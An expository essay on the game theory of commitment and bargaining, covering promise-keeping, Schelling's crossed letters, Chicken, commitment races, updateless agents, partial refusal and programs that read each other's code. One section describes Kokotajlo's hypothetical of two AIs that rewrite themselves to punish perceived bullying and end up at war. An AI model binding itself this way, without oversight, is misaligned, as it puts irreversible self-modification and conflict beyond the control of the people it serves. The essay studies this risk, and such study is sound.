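An economist might say that none of this calls for a new account of rationality. If people dislike breaking their word, that dislike belongs in their payoffs like anything else they care about. Natural selection could have changed what people want while they still choose as the ordinary theory describes. Two versions of this idea are Schwarz's hitchhiker, who pays because he would hate to cheat the driver, and MacIntosh's agent, who comes to care about his promise.

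Much of the evidence fits this view. Vanberg described his result as a preference for keeping promises, and Hirshleifer and Frank explain how such a preference could benefit the person who has it overall. Gauthier partly agreed. Plato's character Glaucon claimed that a just man with a ring that made him invisible would behave as badly as anyone else. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier replied that a man who would do so isn't truly just, because what a just person recognises as just engages his feelings.

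The economist has still changed the problem, because the early farmer's payoffs were supposed to include everything he cared about. A farmer who would feel guilty has different payoffs, so he never faced the original problem. Guilt explains why many real farmers can trust each other, but it does not show whether a farmer without such feelings has a reason to keep his word.

The two accounts also imply different limits on when a person will keep his word. Suppose breaking his word would cause the early farmer guilt as bad for him as losing 5. He will return the help if he loses 4 by doing so, but not if he loses 6. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, he should return it as long as he ends up better off than if he had never given his assurance, which means whenever he loses less than the 10 he gained. An agent who follows Gauthier will therefore keep some promises that guilt of this size would not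 make him keep, and his neighbour doesn't have to guess how guilty he would feel.

Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment can't show whether people kept their promises out of mild guilt or because they reasoned as Gauthier recommends. Keeping the promise to roll the die cost B only $4 and left B with $10, compared with $5 if A had stayed out. Researchers could raise the cost to $8, so that B would end up with $6 by keeping the promise and $14 by breaking it. People who keep their word out of mild guilt should then start to take the $14, while people who reason as Gauthier recommends should still roll.

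## What happens when both sides can commit?

Kahn's driver wins by throwing out his steering wheel because his opponent can still steer. The house buyer's bet works because the seller has not made a bet of her own. Schelling knew that such tactics are often open to both sides. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely to the offer he has made. If two people there know each other's limits, whoever speaks first names a price the other can barely accept, and the other accepts it.

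### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling then supposed that the two have to bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would take $16,000. If the buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 when the seller has already signed one demanding $19,000, they have no sale, although any price between $16,000 and $20,000 would have suited them both.

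Let *m* be the chance that the seller's letter is already on its way. Signing is worth 4,000(1 − *m*) to the buyer. If he waits and her letter comes, he pays $19,000 and gains $1,000. If it doesn't come, suppose they haggle and settle on $18,000, and he gains $2,000. Waiting is therefore worth 1,000*m* + 2,000(1 − *m*), and he should sign if *m* is below two thirds. The seller has even less reason to wait, because the buyer's letter would leave her with no gain. She should sign unless she is certain that he already has. Both can therefore have good reason to sign, and if both do, they lose the sale.

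Being out of reach can protect a person from threats, and it helps here too. If the seller knows the buyer can't receive letters, she knows that only her own restraint can prevent a deadlock.

In Chicken, two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels crash. With the payoffs from Slantchev's crisis game, a driver who discards his wheel gets 1 if the other driver still has hers and −5 if she doesn't. If he keeps his wheel, he gets −1 when he sees her discard hers. If neither discards a wheel, they play the ordinary game, which is worth −0.2 to him. He should discard his wheel only if the chance that she is discarding hers at the same moment is below about 23 per cent.

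Schelling suggested, not very seriously, that the right of way between two drivers might go to the first who becomes visibly insured against everything. That driver no longer has any reason to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. The second driver can't do the same, because no company will insure her once the first is covered. If only one side can obtain a commitment device, there is no risk that both will commit themselves with it.

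Once both sides have committed, each needs an excuse to retreat. Schelling advised a negotiator to help his opponent find one, for example by showing that a word such as "productivity" in the opponent's stated principle is ambiguous enough to allow a concession. The loopholes that weaken a threat beforehand are useful at this point. The two sides could also agree at the start that commitments become binding only after a delay, during which either can withdraw. That would prevent accidents like the crossed letters, but each side would still prefer the other to withdraw.

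### Models of breakdown

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's account into a formal model in 1982. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can stand firm or back down. Backing down carries a penalty. Each bargainer learns the size of his own penalty after making his demand, but doesn't learn his opponent's. A bargainer may therefore demand a lot in the hope that his own penalty will be large and his opponent's small. If both penalties turn out to be large, neither bargainer backs down and they reach no deal, although neither has made a mistake.

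Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied a simpler model in 2008, in which trying to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability *q*. Suppose two people are dividing $10. If neither is committed, they take $5 each. If one is committed to taking practically everything, the other accepts the few cents that remain. If both are, they get nothing. With *q* at 80 per cent, and ignoring the small cost, their average payoffs in dollars are as follows (the first person's comes first):

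| | Second person tries to commit | Second person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First person tries to commit** | 1.80, 1.80 | 9, 1 |
| **First person waits** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

As in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. Both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and they end up with an average of $1.80 each instead of $5. Committing to only $5 would avoid the conflict, but someone who waits can expect at least as much without paying to commit, so nobody commits to so little. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that whenever attempts can fail and the cost of trying is low enough, the only outcome that survives repeated elimination of inferior strategies is that both try to take everything. Bargaining then breaks down with probability *q*².

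If attempts to commit never fail, the game becomes more like Chicken. A person who knows that his opponent will be committed to taking everything gains nothing by committing too, so he avoids the burden of doing so. Either person may then take everything, or both may choose at random whether to commit, which carries a high risk of conflict.

Weak commitments do little harm. If *q* is 10 per cent, both succeed only one time in a hundred and each person expects $4.95. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur proved that when bargainers are unsure whether their commitments will hold, every equilibrium outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution as their power to commit shrinks to zero. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the generalised version can give one side's gain more weight. With $10 and equal weights, each person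 gets $5.

### Committing before thinking

The bargainers in these models understand the game before they commit. But Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that the advantage of going first can push agents to commit before they have thought enough to know what to commit to.

His argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is worth more. Among such agents, one that commits early can largely control those that commit later.

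"Early" here means before an agent learns of another's commitment, rather than early in time. An agent that predicts others well might work out what a rival has committed to long before they meet. If it is a consequentialist, it will then submit, so it has a reason to avoid thinking about its rivals until it has bound itself. This puts it in the position of Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters.

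But an agent also needs to think about its rivals to discover which commitments would be disastrous. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both gain if the pot grows, but each wants to be the one who ends the game. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing sooner.

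In his main example, two artificial intelligences think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

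The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. Each values money at face value, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each agent $50, because that makes the product of their gains largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first two thirds of its possible $100 and the second two thirds of its possible $50, or about $67 and $33. If each agent has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, and each sees its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying.

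Kokotajlo thinks this matters more for artificial agents than for people, because an agent that can rewrite its own code might make a commitment that no human could. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to it. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he could not really commit to anything. He offers no formal model and was not certain the problem was a big one.

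### Do updateless agents escape the race?

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, so it may seem to have no need to rush into a commitment in ignorance. If this works, it can think for as long as it likes and then do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, ignoring anything it has learned that would weaken its position.

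DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this might prevent careless commitments. If the two AIs went to war only because one had never considered the other's standard of fairness, that AI could consider it later and change its mind. But knowing what the other side has demanded is what weakens an agent's position most. Two updateless agents that both ignore that knowledge are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has reason to drive straight if, before learning anything, it expected the other to swerve, and they may have started with different expectations.

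A blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1 million each. The argument for commitment applies equally to both. The victim can adopt a policy of refusing no matter what the blackmailer is like, which deters any blackmailer who looks at that policy before deciding whether to threaten. The blackmailer can adopt a policy of threatening no matter what the victim is like, which gets $1,000 from any victim who looks at that policy before deciding whether to pay. If both adopt these policies, the secret comes out and each loses $1 million.

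As before, the victim does better to refuse than to pay if fewer than one blackmailer in 1,000 would make the threat even knowing the victim would refuse. The blackmailer does better to make unconditional threats than to make none if fewer than about one victim in 1,000 would refuse unconditionally. Each could be confident that the other was flexible, so the blackmailer would threaten, the victim would refuse, and both would lose $1 million.

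DiGiovanni argues that even very intelligent agents can end up in a conflict that both regret, because a risky demand can be the best choice for an agent that is unsure about its opponent. People sometimes object that such agents would never let this happen, since both would have preferred some deal. DiGiovanni replies that this confuses what is best ex post with what is best ex ante.

He does not expect most agents to make such demands. More agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so fair demands are usually less risky, and he thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed, since an agent with extreme preferences or unusual expectations might still think an unfair demand is worth the risk.

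### Refusing only some of the time

An agent facing a committed opponent can give way only some of the time. Arbital describes an informal proposal by Yudkowsky for the ultimatum game, in which the responder accepts a low offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done slightly better on average by making a fair one.

Suppose $10 is at stake and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers *x*, he keeps 10 − *x* when she accepts, so she should accept with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − *x*). With Arbital's formula, which raises this fraction to the power 1.01, the results are roughly these:

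| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

When he offers $4, she refuses 17 per cent of the time. That is enough to make the offer slightly worse for him than an even split, and she still gets the $4 in most cases.

The same rule works in Chicken. Suppose each driver gets −100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects 2, which we can treat as the fair share. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight by throwing out his steering wheel. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is below 2 when *p* is below about 97.1 per cent. If she swerves 97 per cent of the time, he expects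 4.85 − 3 = 1.85, so he would have done better to toss the coin.

The rule leaves her worse off if he has thrown out the wheel anyway. Her expected payoff is then −3.97, compared with −1 if she always yields. With these payoffs, she gains from the rule only if it leads about half the drivers who would otherwise commit themselves to toss the coin instead. In the ultimatum game, the responder who faces $4 offers has to persuade about 40 per cent of the proposers to offer $5.

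She must also be someone who will drive straight 3 per cent of the time, and the other driver has to know it. Unlike Schelling's rower, who created a risk he did not control, she controls hers, so when she has to act she needs either a device that makes the random choice for her or a disposition to follow through on it.

Refusing low offers only some of the time limits the losses when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose a proposer sincerely thinks he deserves $6 of the $10 and offers $4. A responder who rejects everything below $5 would leave them both with nothing. One who uses Arbital's rule would lose the deal only 17 per cent of the time, wasting $1.70 on average. If the proposer thinks he deserves $9, the average waste rises to $4.50. In Chicken, though, a disagreement about fairness may not justify even a 3 per cent chance of a crash.

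Arbital points out that neither side can gain by claiming more than the other thinks fair, so people have some reason to settle on a common standard of fairness. But the rule does not specify the standard, and Arbital concedes that it may be impossible to derive one from first principles.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that partial refusal prevents conflict only if the other side adjusts to it or has adopted the same standard. He sees no good reason to count on either. The responder doesn't adjust her standard to suit the proposer because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and he may refuse to adjust to hers for the same reason. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still reason differently, because they may notice different evidence or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet.

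Arbital itself gives an example that supports him. A proposer who follows CDT and knows that the responder will reject anything below $9 offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. A responder who follows FDT or a related theory, and knows that the proposer will do this, should therefore hold out for $9. So the theory behind partial refusal also recommends making extreme demands of people who will give in to them, which gives anyone who might face such demands a reason not to give in.

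DiGiovanni also discusses an earlier suggestion of Yudkowsky's. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair and then accepts a series of outcomes that are each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless their ideas of fairness are very different, they should find an outcome both accept, which is wasteful but better than conflict. Since each concession also makes the other side a little worse off, neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

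An agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to join an arrangement that removes the threat of all-out conflict, because the opponent may demand more once it no longer fears that conflict. The opponent could promise not to, but to check that promise, the agent would have to know what the opponent would have demanded without the arrangement.

### Programs that can read each other

Some commitments are safer when both sides make them. Suppose two people each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. The economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither person can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect.

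DiGiovanni stresses that this does not require FDT. A follower of CDT who has to choose between cooperating and defecting will defect. But if he can submit a program, he has an ordinary causal reason to submit one like McAfee's, because the other program will read it and respond.

McAfee's program is fragile, since it would defect against a copy with one extra space in the code. A program called FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem bound to go round in circles, each waiting for a proof about the other. They escape because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The steps are roughly as follows:

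1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The system can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system is sound. But it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it would gain more by defecting. Arbital describes an improved version, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that always cooperate or always defect.

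Programs like these could solve the two farmers' problem. Both farmers prefer helping each other to working alone, so each program only has to make one farmer's help conditional on the other's. Dividing a sum of money is harder because the two sides want different agreements. If one person's program accepts an even split from any program that does the same, the other person can write one that accepts no less than 60 per cent. Each condition is also a demand, and each person still has to choose one before knowing what the other has written. In DiGiovanni's terms, the farmers have a collective action problem, in which everyone agrees on what would be better, while the people dividing the money have a bargaining problem.

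Being able to read the other program can be a disadvantage in Chicken. A program that reads its opponent and makes the best reply will swerve when it meets one that always goes straight, so the second program gets the better outcome without reading anything.

A player can use one commitment both to make cooperation possible and to take most of the benefit. Arbital considers a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat without knowing when it will end. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One player commits himself to cooperating in two rounds out of three as long as the other cooperates in all of them, and to defecting forever if she doesn't. Over three rounds, she gets 4 and he gets 7 if she goes along with this, but she gets only 3 if she refuses.

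She can respond by refusing his terms some of the time. If she thinks 6 each would be fair, she can accept his terms 74 per cent of the time and always defect otherwise. His expected payoff is then 5.96, slightly less than the 6 she considers fair, and hers is 3.74.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the harm from conflict without the parties first agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In Slantchev's crisis game, for example, each side escalates one time in five and expects −0.2. Suppose the two sides could reduce the loss each suffers in a clash from 5 to 2. If they then played the new game in the usual way, each would escalate half the time and expect −0.5, so both would be worse off.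 But if both promised to behave as though the loss were still 5, they would clash just as rarely as before, and each would expect −0.08.

Each side would have to trust the other not to become bolder, so the improvement depends on a promise that someone can check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards, and how hard it is to tell whether a game allows a safe improvement of this kind. They found efficient methods for some cases and proved that others are NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large example in a reasonable time. DiGiovanni thinks safe Pareto improvements are the closest thing he knows to a general answer to bargaining problems, but does not think they are certain to work.
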